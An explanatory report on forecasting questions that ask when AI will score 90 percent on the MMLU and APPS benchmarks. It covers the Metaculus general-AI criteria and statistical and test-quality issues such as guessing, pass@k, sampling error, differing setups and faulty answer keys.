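# Forecasts for AI reaching 90 percent accuracy on question-answering and code-writing benchmarks

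## The two tests and where the 90 percent targets come from

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. Because the tasks stay the same from year to year, the scores also give a rough record of progress. The best score to date, meaning the highest reported for any model by a given day, is public.

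Forecasters like benchmarks because a score can settle a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether AI will "understand the law" by 2030 may well still disagree in 2030, even with the system in front of them. If they had bet on whether a model would correctly answer 90 percent of a published set of law questions, they could settle the bet by looking up the score. Metaculus, a website where users put probabilities on future events, depends on checkable questions like this because it can score its users only after someone has ruled on what happened. Forecasters call that ruling the question's resolution.

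The best-known forecast with a 90 percent threshold is a Metaculus question about the first "general" AI system. It uses two existing benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and APPS (programming problems). Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was first author on both papers.

### MMLU

MMLU stands for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted a harder test because models kept quickly mastering the existing ones. The top models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, after about a year. They did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Those benchmarks mostly tested how well models handled language, whereas MMLU covers 57 subjects that people have to study, including elementary mathematics, US history, marketing and professional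 law.

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some came from practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, others from undergraduate courses or questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. A few fields appear at more than one level. High School Psychology resembles the Advanced Placement psychology exam for American high school students, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the exam that licenses psychologists. The collection has 15,908 questions, of which 14,079 make up the test itself, with at least 100 in every subject.

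Every question has four possible answers, one of which is counted as correct. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75 but leaves out one of the two ends. A more advanced question, in Professional Medicine, describes a 33-year-old man with abnormal blood results after surgery to remove his thyroid, and the candidate has to work out which of four blood vessels the surgeon damaged.

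Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions from that subject, and the new question, followed by the word "Answer". The model computes a probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The model does not have to explain its reasoning. There is no partial credit, and random guessing earns 25 percent.

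In 2020 most models did little better than that. GPT-3, a large language model OpenAI released that year, came in four sizes. The three smaller ones scored about 25 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 43.9 percent. A much smaller model, UnifiedQA, set the first record on MMLU with 48.9 percent, because its developers had already trained it on other question-answering datasets. Crowd workers with no special training got 34.5 percent, and the paper estimated expert level at 89.8 percent, very close to the threshold Metaculus later used.

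GPT-3's accuracy varied widely by subject. It answered 69 percent of the questions on US foreign policy correctly but only 26 percent of those on college chemistry, barely above chance. It also did better on college medicine (47.4 percent) than on elementary mathematics (29.9 percent), although students learn elementary mathematics first. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unclear whether building larger models would be enough to solve the test, and they expected it to remain a useful target for a long time.

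### APPS

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced the programming test eight months later. APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard, contains 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, including Codeforces, Kattis and Codewars. Each problem is described in ordinary English, in 293 words on average, and the model has to write a Python program that solves it.

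The code-writing benchmark has 131,777 test cases, each consisting of an input and the output a correct program should produce. The grader runs the model's program on a problem's inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. The benchmark uses test cases rather than an answer key like MMLU's because many different programs can solve the same problem.

Inspect Evals' *APPS*, part of a UK government library of ready-made tests for AI models, includes a problem that shows how this works. In the imaginary country of Berland, a year is lucky if its number has at most one digit other than zero. The years 5, 100 and 40,000 are lucky; 12 and 3,001 are not. The program receives the current year, which can be anything from 1 to a billion, and must print how long the residents will wait for the next lucky year. The sample has three test cases:

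| Current year (input) | Next lucky year | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 201 | 300 | 99 |
| 4000 | 5000 | 1000 |

A good solution adds one to the first digit of the year, replaces the remaining digits with zeros, and subtracts the current year. A less efficient program might check each following year in turn. It would pass all three cases above, but starting from the year one billion it would need a billion steps. Inspect Evals stops any program that runs longer than 120 seconds. The software extracts the code from the model's reply, runs it in a closed-off environment, and records a success only if every test case passes.

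Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which a model's program passes every test case. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the average share of test cases passed, because they worried that strict accuracy would hide early progress. They expected researchers to stop using the average once models became good enough.

Half of the 10,000 problems are for training and half for testing. The test half has three levels:

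- 1,000 introductory problems, which a programmer with a year or two of experience can solve without complicated algorithms, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text.
- 3,000 interview problems, which need more thought about algorithms or about ways of organising data, at roughly the level of a technical job interview.
- 1,000 competition problems, at the level of the hardest school and university programming contests.

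The middle level, "interview," matters most here because the Metaculus threshold applies to it. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the problems by the difficulty ratings of the websites they came from. On Kattis, for instance, problems rated between 3 and 5 were classed as interview problems. The label therefore refers to a range of difficulty, and the problems may never have been asked in an actual interview.

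The first results were very low. The table shows strict accuracy, in percent, for one program per problem.

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

GPT-3 solved three problems out of 5,000, two introductory and one interview, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it might have memorised the interview problem or solved it by luck. About 59 percent of its programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, so they could not run. Comparing GPT-3 with the two smaller models is somewhat unfair, because it saw only two worked examples, while the researchers had trained the smaller models on the training half of APPS. But the smaller models also did poorly. The best interview score in the table, 0.70 percent,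 comes to 21 problems out of 3,000, while a score of 90 percent would require 2,700.

Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. GPT-Neo's score on introductory problems rose from 3.9 percent to 5.5 percent when the best of five programs counted. Codex, an OpenAI model trained specifically on code, solved 4.14 percent of the introductory problems with one attempt and 25 percent with a thousand. A forecast about APPS therefore has to specify how many attempts the model gets. The usual choice is one, called top-1 or pass@1.

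Researchers still use APPS, even though the field moves quickly. *ARIADNE* (2026), which presents a system for writing competition programs, reports results on it and on newer collections such as LiveCodeBench.

### The Metaculus question on general AI

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened the question on 23 August 2020. That was shortly before the MMLU paper appeared and about nine months before APPS, so neither benchmark can have been part of the original wording. Someone wrote them in later. The fullest version of the later text is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a mirror of the Metaculus question, set up to resolve in the same way, and it has four criteria:

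- **A Turing test.** The system must reliably pass for human over two hours of conversation that can include text, images and audio files. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and to try to unmask the machine.
- **A model car.** Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, on its own.
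- **MMLU.** The system must reach a mean accuracy of at least 90 percent across all subjects. The Manifold text adds that it must reach at least 75 percent in every single subject.
- **APPS.** The system must reach at least 90 percent top-1 strict accuracy on the interview-level problems.

One "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. A developer could not just combine a chatbot, a code generator and a robot controller and enter them as one system.

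Because one system must meet all four criteria, the median date for the whole question cannot be earlier than the median date for its hardest criterion, and it may be much later than the dates for the easier ones. The headline date on the Metaculus page is therefore a poor guide to when models will score 90 percent on MMLU or APPS. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of such questions that Alvin Ånestrand published in early 2025, names robotics as the probable bottleneck, provided that APPS does not contain too many errors.

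The rules for resolution are loose enough that the question could, in principle, resolve without anyone publishing an APPS score. A public demonstration that meets all four criteria would settle it, but so would a confident and credible statement from a developer that its system could meet them. Failing both, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. The official date would then be the day the developer first publicly described the system and its abilities, which could be some time before the ruling.

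The 75 percent minimum was once part of the Metaculus text, not an addition by Manifold. *Forecasting AGI* quotes the Metaculus criterion with the minimum included, and a comment under Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* gives the same two numbers. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, keeps copies of the pages it cites. Its entry *Metaculus Question* has the text from 26 February 2026, which includes only the 90 percent mean, and the 15 March 2026 copy in its *Metaculus AGI Question* has the same wording. Metaculus must have dropped the minimum between early 2025 and late February 2026, but the exact date and the reason are not known.

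The change makes the criterion easier to meet. A system that scores 91.2 percent in 56 of the subjects and only 25 percent, the level of guessing, in the last one has a mean just over 90 percent, so it passes under the newer wording but fails under the older. GPT-3's results show that such uneven scores were a realistic worry in 2020. The effect on the whole question is probably small, because the car and Turing test requirements remain. Still, the crowd's dates from early 2025 and from 2026 are answers to slightly different questions, and readers of the Manifold mirror may be betting on wording that Metaculus has since replaced.

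Some forecasters doubt that the criteria capture general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small market about this. Its creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still meet every condition. The creator will decide the market by whether the system that meets them seems to deserve the name "general AI", which brings back the personal judgement that a numerical threshold was supposed to remove. I think the doubt is reasonable, but it is more an objection to the name than to the thresholds, which can be checked whatever the system is called.

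### Other questions built on the same tests

Several other questions each use a single benchmark, so they are cleaner evidence about scores. In September 2020, the month of the MMLU paper, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) opened a question on MMLU alone, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions*, which asked when AI would become competent across the benchmark's fields. For code, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) opened on 18 June 2021, within weeks of the release of APPS. It has a lower threshold than the general AI question but harder problems, and it also allows only one try.

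Other questions fix the date and leave the score open. A Metaculus question on top-1 accuracy for the introductory APPS problems covers the years 2022 to 2025, and Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* does the same for MMLU. "State of the art" here means the best score to date. Forecasts for both kinds of question draw on the same beliefs about progress. But a question about a date can stay open for decades if no model reaches the target or nobody runs the test, whereas a question about a score closes on schedule, though it too depends on someone having tested the best models by then.

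The combination of tests also appears outside Metaculus. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, some experts and some forecasters with strong track records, predicted long-term risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the text of a four-part question on advanced AI. It keeps the adversarial Turing test, the question answering and the interview-level APPS problems. It needs no robot, because it replaces the model car with an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system must learn in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

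By 2024 forecasters had begun to use the same 90 percent target for newer tests. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) is about a benchmark of real software bugs, where a model has to fix an existing program instead of writing a short one from scratch.

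## What a score of 90 percent means

To produce a score, the tester writes a prompt, the model replies, software picks the answer out of the reply and marks it, and a formula combines the marks into a single percentage. A different choice at any step can move the same model's score from one side of 90 percent to the other.

GPT-3's MMLU score depended on both the prompt and the marking rule. Hendrycks and colleagues got 43.9 percent when they put solved examples before each question, but about 37.7 percent without them. They marked the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, so every question produced a valid answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of many models on many benchmarks, counted an answer only if it exactly matched the correct choice, so a model can lose the mark by giving the right answer in the wrong format.

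### Guessing

Random guessing on MMLU earns 25 percent, so a score of 90 percent overstates how many answers a model knows. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets all of the first group right and a quarter of the second, so its score is k + 0.25 × (1 − k). If the score is 0.90, then:

k = (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 86.7 percent

The correction is small for high scores and grows as scores fall. It lowers GPT-3's score from 43.9 percent to 25.2 percent and the crowd workers' score from 34.5 percent to 12.7 percent.

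The formula assumes that the model either answers a question reliably or guesses at random among the four options. This is too simple, because a model that can rule out two options has an even chance of guessing correctly. If that were true of every question it couldn't answer reliably, a score of 90 percent would mean that it could reliably answer only 80 percent of the questions. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but the real figure could be several points lower.

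APPS scores need hardly any correction for guessing, because a program has almost no chance of printing the right output for 20 different inputs by luck, except where the tests are weak. In this respect, 90 percent on APPS is a stricter requirement than 90 percent on MMLU.

### Averages, minimums and the expert level

The Metaculus question now requires a mean of 90 percent across MMLU's subjects, but no longer requires at least 75 percent in each. The invented percentage scores below are for a test with four subjects.

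| Subject | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 200 | 92 | 99 |
| World history | 200 | 91 | 98 |
| Physics | 100 | 89 | 97 |
| Law | 500 | 88 | 66 |
| **Mean of the four subjects** | | 90 | 90 |
| **Lowest subject** | | 88 | 66 |
| **Share of all 1,000 questions** | | 89.5 | 82.1 |

Both models meet the current criterion, but model B fails the older one because of its law score. Neither model answers 90 percent of all the questions correctly, since half of them are about law. MMLU's subjects also have different numbers of questions, and the main results in the MMLU paper are weighted averages. Before using a developer's MMLU score to resolve the forecast, a judge should find out whether it is a weighted or unweighted average.

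Real models have been just as uneven. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU but scored above 90 percent in four subjects, including sociology and international law. In four other subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, it did worse than Gopher, an older model whose average was 7.6 points lower.

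*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) examined the answers of 4,272 models from an archived public leaderboard. Every marketing question was answered correctly by more than half of the models, but most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics were answered correctly by fewer than half. Whether models like these reach a minimum score in every subject therefore depends largely on how well they do in mathematics.

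Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their expert level of 89.8 percent without giving experts the test. For questions from real exams, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, one who did better than 95 percent of the others. This was about 87 percent on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the source of the Professional Medicine questions. Where they had no such figure, they made what they call an "educated guess".

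The estimate is therefore for a team in which a top medical candidate answers the medical questions, a top law candidate answers the law questions, and so on. No single person is likely to come close in all 57 subjects. The estimate also defines an expert as a strong exam candidate, but a doctor with twenty years of experience might well do worse on practice questions than a student who has just revised for them.

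*MMMU* (2023), which introduced a test with images in 30 subjects, reports that the weakest human expert scored 76.2 percent, the middle one 82.6 and the best 88.6. The questions are different, so these scores don't apply to MMLU, but the 12-point spread suggests that "expert level" covers a wide range of scores. A model that gets 90 percent on MMLU is 0.2 points, or about 28 questions, above the expert estimate of 89.8 percent, which is partly guesswork.

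### Marking programs

For code, the first choice is between strict accuracy and the average share of test cases passed. Let pass(p, t) be 1 if the program for problem p passes test case t, and 0 if it fails. With P problems, and T test cases for a given problem, Hendrycks and colleagues define the two scores as follows:

- **Test case average:** for each problem, add up pass(p, t) over all the test cases and divide by T. Then average over the P problems.
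- **Strict accuracy:** for each problem, multiply all the values of pass(p, t) together. Then average over the P problems.

Under strict accuracy, a program that fails any test case gets no credit for that problem. If a model's programs fail one test case in 20 on every problem because they mishandle an unusual input, the model's test case average is 95 percent but its strict accuracy is zero.

On the introductory problems in APPS, GPT-Neo's programs passed 14.7 percent of the test cases on average (the test case average), and 3.9 percent of the programs passed every case (strict accuracy). Problems in the test half of APPS have 21 test cases on average, and a program with an independent 14.7 percent chance of passing each one would almost never pass all 21. Strict accuracy is higher than that would suggest because a program that uses the right method tends to pass every case, while one that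 uses the wrong method fails most of them.

The second choice is the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex on HumanEval, a new benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Simply making k attempts and checking them gives a noisy result, so they generated a larger number of attempts, n, and counted the correct ones, c. For each problem they then calculated:

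pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them work. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and C(7, 5) = 21 of these include only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7 percent, whereas pass@1 is 30 percent.

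Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of calculating 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 83.2 percent, produces answers that are too low on average. The 30 percent is only an estimate, and an underestimate lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. Their formula avoids this bias by averaging over every possible group of five attempts, each of which is a fair sample.

On HumanEval, the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 46.8 percent with ten and 72.3 percent with a hundred. If it had a 28.8 percent chance of solving every problem, ten attempts would have been enough to solve about 97 percent. But its chances varied widely, and were 90, 17 and 0.5 percent on three example problems in the Codex paper. Extra attempts help most on problems that a model sometimes solves, and do little on those far beyond its ability.

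Even "one attempt" can be ambiguous. APPS problem statements include a few sample inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem, discarded any that failed these examples, and scored one attempt from the rest. This raised its score on the interview problems from 0.14 to 2.64 percent. Both figures are a kind of pass@1, because only one program per problem has to pass the full set of tests. The Metaculus criterion requires "top-1" accuracy, which doesn't clearly rule out filtering programs this way.

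Some testers ask another model to judge the programs instead of running them, which can hide serious failures. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a model with a retrained version of it. About 67 percent of the retrained version's answers were invalid, compared with 0.4 percent of the original's. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge scored the two models 0.7 points apart, but running the programs showed a gap of 16 points. APPS avoids this risk because it runs the programs.

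### Sampling error

A score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. For a score p on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error at 90 percent (points) | Lowest score with the whole interval above 90 |
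|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 | 93.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.3 | 92.4 |
| APPS, interview level | 3,000 | 0.5 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.25 | 90.5 |

(The MMLU paper counts 14,079 test questions, but the released test file has 14,042.)

The Metaculus question is about these particular 3,000 interview problems, so a model that solves 2,700 of them has reached 90 percent. The broader claim that a model can solve 90 percent of problems of this kind requires a margin, so the model would need to solve about 2,731.

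The formula can also give too small a standard error. Questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Luck affects a minimum score more than a mean, because a single MMLU subject may have only 100 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent in such a subject has about a 9 percent chance of scoring below 75. Across ten such subjects, the chance of at least one score below 75 is around 60 percent. Under the older Metaculus wording, a model could therefore have failed by chance even if its true accuracy was high enough in every subject.

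A model's answers vary randomly, so running it twice on the same questions gives slightly different scores. Miller recommends running each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. Further answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier results, because doing so can change the score itself.

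*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.4 percent over five runs on the 100 latest hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The 95 percent interval across runs was 1.4 points either way, so even for these exact 100 problems, it's unclear whether the model's long-run average is above 90. Some forecasts are about the best score to date, which tends to cross a threshold slightly too early because it is the highest of many noisy results.

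### One model, two scores

The test setup can affect a score more than sampling error does. For example, *DeepSeek-V4*'s developer and an outside tester reported scores for it on opposite sides of 90 percent.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own models, gives three pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench for the larger version, V4-Pro. The model solved 56.8 percent of the problems without extended thinking and 89.8 percent in "High" mode, and it passed 90 percent only in "Max" mode, where it solved 93.5 percent.

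Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, reports a score of 87.48 percent in *LiveCodeBench* (2026). The six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.96 points for a later release with nearly the same score.

A smaller thinking budget doesn't seem to explain it either. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4* lists maximum effort, a temperature of 1 and a limit of 384,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the same settings as in DeepSeek's report. The prompt is a possible cause, because Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a copy of the developer's description of the model, mentions a special system prompt for Max mode. The two testers may also have used different selections of problems, or different software to extract and run the code.

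Other models tested by both give a clue. The scores are in percent.

| Model | DeepSeek's report | Vals AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 88.5 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.6 | 86.8 | 2.8 |

DeepSeek's figures are higher for its competitors as well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also falls on different sides of the 90 percent line depending on the source. If DeepSeek ran these tests itself, as its complaints about competitors' busy servers suggest, more than half of the six-point difference probably comes from a general difference in setup. The remaining two or three points are specific to DeepSeek's own model and might come from the special prompt, or from DeepSeek knowing better than anyone else how to run the model.

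Smaller details matter too:

- **Length limits.** When Gao and colleagues raised the limit on each answer from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 66.8 to 70.0 percent. More room didn't always help, though. On one problem the model repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.
- **Refusals.** Claude Fable 5 produced no code in nine of its 500 runs, and six of those were safety refusals. Without the nine, its score would be 92.1 percent instead of 90.4.
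- **Serving software.** *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) ran one small model on 40 LiveCodeBench problems using different software. The number solved varied by a few problems, because tiny numerical differences decided between next words that were almost equally likely. On a set this small, each problem is worth 2.5 points.

Published error bars usually leave out the effects of prompts, deployment settings and randomness in the model's output. Vals AI says this is true of its own error bars for benchmarks it runs once. A forecasting question with a 90 percent threshold should therefore specify whose test counts. If it accepts any credible report, the result from the most favourable setup will usually decide the outcome.

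### Errors in a chain of steps

A model that scores 90 percent gets one answer in ten wrong, and at that error rate the chance of failing a task rises quickly with the number of steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the task about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete 90 percent of such tasks, it would need to get about 99 percent of the steps right.

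Early code models showed this kind of decline. Chen and colleagues made up problems by chaining simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. They pointed out that a human programmer who can chain two such operations can normally chain more.

The 35 percent figure depends on errors at different steps being independent, however. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of the tasks, perhaps because those tasks involve something the model can't do, it will complete the other 90 percent. If each step instead goes wrong in a different tenth of the tasks, the model will never complete one. A 90 percent success rate per step is therefore consistent with any success rate from 0 to 90 percent for the whole task. GPT-Neo's results on APPS, where passes and failures clustered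 by problem, suggest that real errors are often far from independent.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a theoretical explanation for why tasks might differ. In his model, the accumulated error stays below a limit when each part of an output depends mainly on nearby parts, which he takes to be typical of code. If distant parts depend on each other, as in long free-form writing, the accumulated error can't be reduced below a certain level. He also shows that occasional intervention by a reliable checker can reduce the damage.

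Checking each step and retrying the failures could raise a model's success rate on a ten-step task from 35 to about 90 percent. This assumes that the checker catches every error and that the model gets one more try, again with a 90 percent chance of success, so each step fails only 1 percent of the time. The estimate is optimistic because real checkers miss errors and a model that has failed once is more likely than usual to fail again.

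In a system built by Gao and colleagues, one copy of a model plans the work, other copies carry out one task at a time and leave notes in shared files, and the software tries the program on sample tests where it can. Qwen3.8-27B solved 66.8 percent of the problems in a single call and 92.4 percent with this system, even though it took many more steps. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed the improvement to splitting up the problem and keeping notes, so checking may have contributed only a little. Some of the other models they tried gained nothing or got worse.

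## Wrong answer keys and weak program tests

A perfect solver would not score 100 percent on MMLU, because some answers in the benchmark's key are wrong. If the key lists B and the right answer is C, a model that answers C loses the point. Code benchmarks can also fail a program that works, or pass a faulty one because no test includes the input that breaks it. These errors can put a 90 percent threshold out of reach or make it easier to reach without any change in the models.

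### Errors in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), fourteen annotators checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 chosen at random from each of the 57 subjects. They looked for each question's original source, compared the source's answer with MMLU's key, and then used their own expertise to decide whether the key was right. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, labels each question as sound or identifies what is wrong with it.

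| Type of error | Estimated share of MMLU (percent) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there |
| Unclear options | 0.44 | A copying error splits one option into two |
| No correct option | 0.62 | The right option disappears when someone cuts five options to four |
| Several correct options | 1.54 | Two options are the same logical formula, with and without a pair of brackets |
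| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42 | The key for a chemistry question disagrees with the exam it came from |
| **Total** | **6.49** | |

The total of 6.49 percent accounts for the subjects' different sizes. It is uncertain by roughly one percentage point either way, mostly because the annotators checked only 100 of the 1,534 professional law questions.

The errors are unevenly spread across subjects. The annotators found none in nine subjects, including philosophy and prehistory, but 57 of the 100 virology questions were faulty, and 33 of those had a wrong answer in the key. Many of the 33 are easy questions, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the answers were copied from a textbook. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25 and professional law 18.

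The labels also depend on judgement. Gema and colleagues measured agreement between three annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.96 for formal logic but only 0.67 for virology, so another team might get a somewhat different figure from 57 percent.

Removing the faulty questions changed how models ranked. Ten leading models scored between 55 and 60 percent on virology as a whole, and between 86 and 93 percent on the 43 sound questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from eighth among these ten to joint first. It had been 16th in the original ranking, which covered dozens of models. Only three correct answers separated the best and worst of the ten on the 43 questions, so the rise of 26 to 36 points in every model's score is much stronger evidence than the change in ranking that the answer key was at fault.

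### The highest score a perfect solver can expect

Let e be the share of faulty items in a benchmark, and m the chance that a perfect solver's answer to a faulty item matches the key anyway. The solver gets all the sound items right, plus a fraction m of the faulty ones. Its expected score, the benchmark's ceiling, is therefore:

ceiling = (1 − e) + e × m

If m is 0, the solver loses a point on every faulty item. If m is 0.25, the solver does as well on the faulty items as someone guessing among four options.

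| | Faulty items (percent) | Ceiling if m = 0 | Ceiling if m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MMLU questions | 6.49 | 93.5 | 95.1 |
| Unweighted mean of the 57 subjects | 5.93 | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Virology | 57 | 43 | 57.3 |

The Metaculus question on general AI requires a mean across subjects, so the second row applies. A score of 90 percent is possible, but to reach it a model has to answer about 94 to 96 percent of the sound questions correctly. If scores are levelling off, a lower ceiling also means they reach 90 percent later.

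The older Metaculus wording, which Manifold's copy keeps, also requires at least 75 percent in every subject. Annotators checked 100 randomly chosen virology questions and found 57 faulty, including 33 with wrong answer keys. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on those 33, so it could score at most 67 percent on the sample. Unless the 66 unchecked virology questions are far cleaner, a model could reach 75 percent only by repeating some of the key's mistakes.

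For most other subjects, assuming that m is 0 is too pessimistic. A professional law question may not say which country's law applies, but a candidate who assumes American law will often give the expected answer. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, allow a rough estimate of m. In college chemistry it scored 59 percent on all 100 questions and 73 percent on the 75 sound ones, or about 55 right answers. That leaves about four matches among the 25 faulty questions, or 17 percent. The same calculation for four subjects gives:

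| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Of these, wrong key | Score on all (percent) | Score on sound questions (percent) | Estimated m (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 59 | 73 | 17 |
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 60 | 91 | 37 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 75 | 77 | 66 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 93 | 96 | 84 |

The estimates are rough, especially for law, where the labels cover a small part of the subject. But the pattern makes sense, since the model seldom matched the key where most faults were wrong answers and usually matched it where the questions were merely unclear. Some matches may come from memorization, which Gema and colleagues suspect in professional law and formal logic, where models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

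The types of error also allow a better estimate of the ceiling for MMLU as a whole. A perfect solver would lose about 2.7 points if it missed every question with a wrong key, half of those with several correct options, and three quarters of those with no correct option. It would lose another 2.2 points if it did no better than chance on questions with unclear wording or options, and none if it always guessed what the examiner meant. On these assumptions the ceiling is between 95 and 97 percent.

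### Programs that pass by mistake

Passing a set of tests shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. APPS has an average of 21 test cases per problem, but some problems may have far fewer, and several cases may check much the same thing.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced a DeepMind system for programming contests, gives an early estimate of how often wrong programs pass a benchmark's tests. The researchers gave a small model 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, chose 50 problems that it had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each. Sixty percent of these programs were wrong, and another 10 percent were correct but too slow. On HumanEval, with 200 attempts per problem, 30 percent were wrong.

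These rates don't apply to a strong model with one attempt. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in a thousand of its programs passes the tests anyway. With 10,000 attempts, it will produce about ten false passes, and the problem will almost certainly count as solved. With the single attempt that the Metaculus question allows, the chance of a false pass is 0.1 percent.

Some tests are weak because Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS, doesn't show long test cases in full, so a dataset copied from the site lacks many of the largest inputs. The DeepMind researchers created more tests for their own dataset, CodeContests, by making small changes to existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. These steps cut false passes from 62 to 4 percent, although many slow programs still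 passed.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) did something similar for HumanEval. One HumanEval problem is to return, in sorted order, the elements that two lists share. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then put them into a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. On the benchmark's few small inputs the elements happened to come out in order anyway, so the program passed. It failed a new test with the list 6, 8, 1.

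The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, compared with about 10 in the original. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent because 20 of the 145 programs that had passed, or 14 percent, failed the new tests. Two open models that had tied or trailed ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The choice of tests mattered more than their number, since a careful selection of about 16 per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0 percent, close to its score on the full set.

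Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, the programs meant to show the right behaviour. One, written to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had detected.

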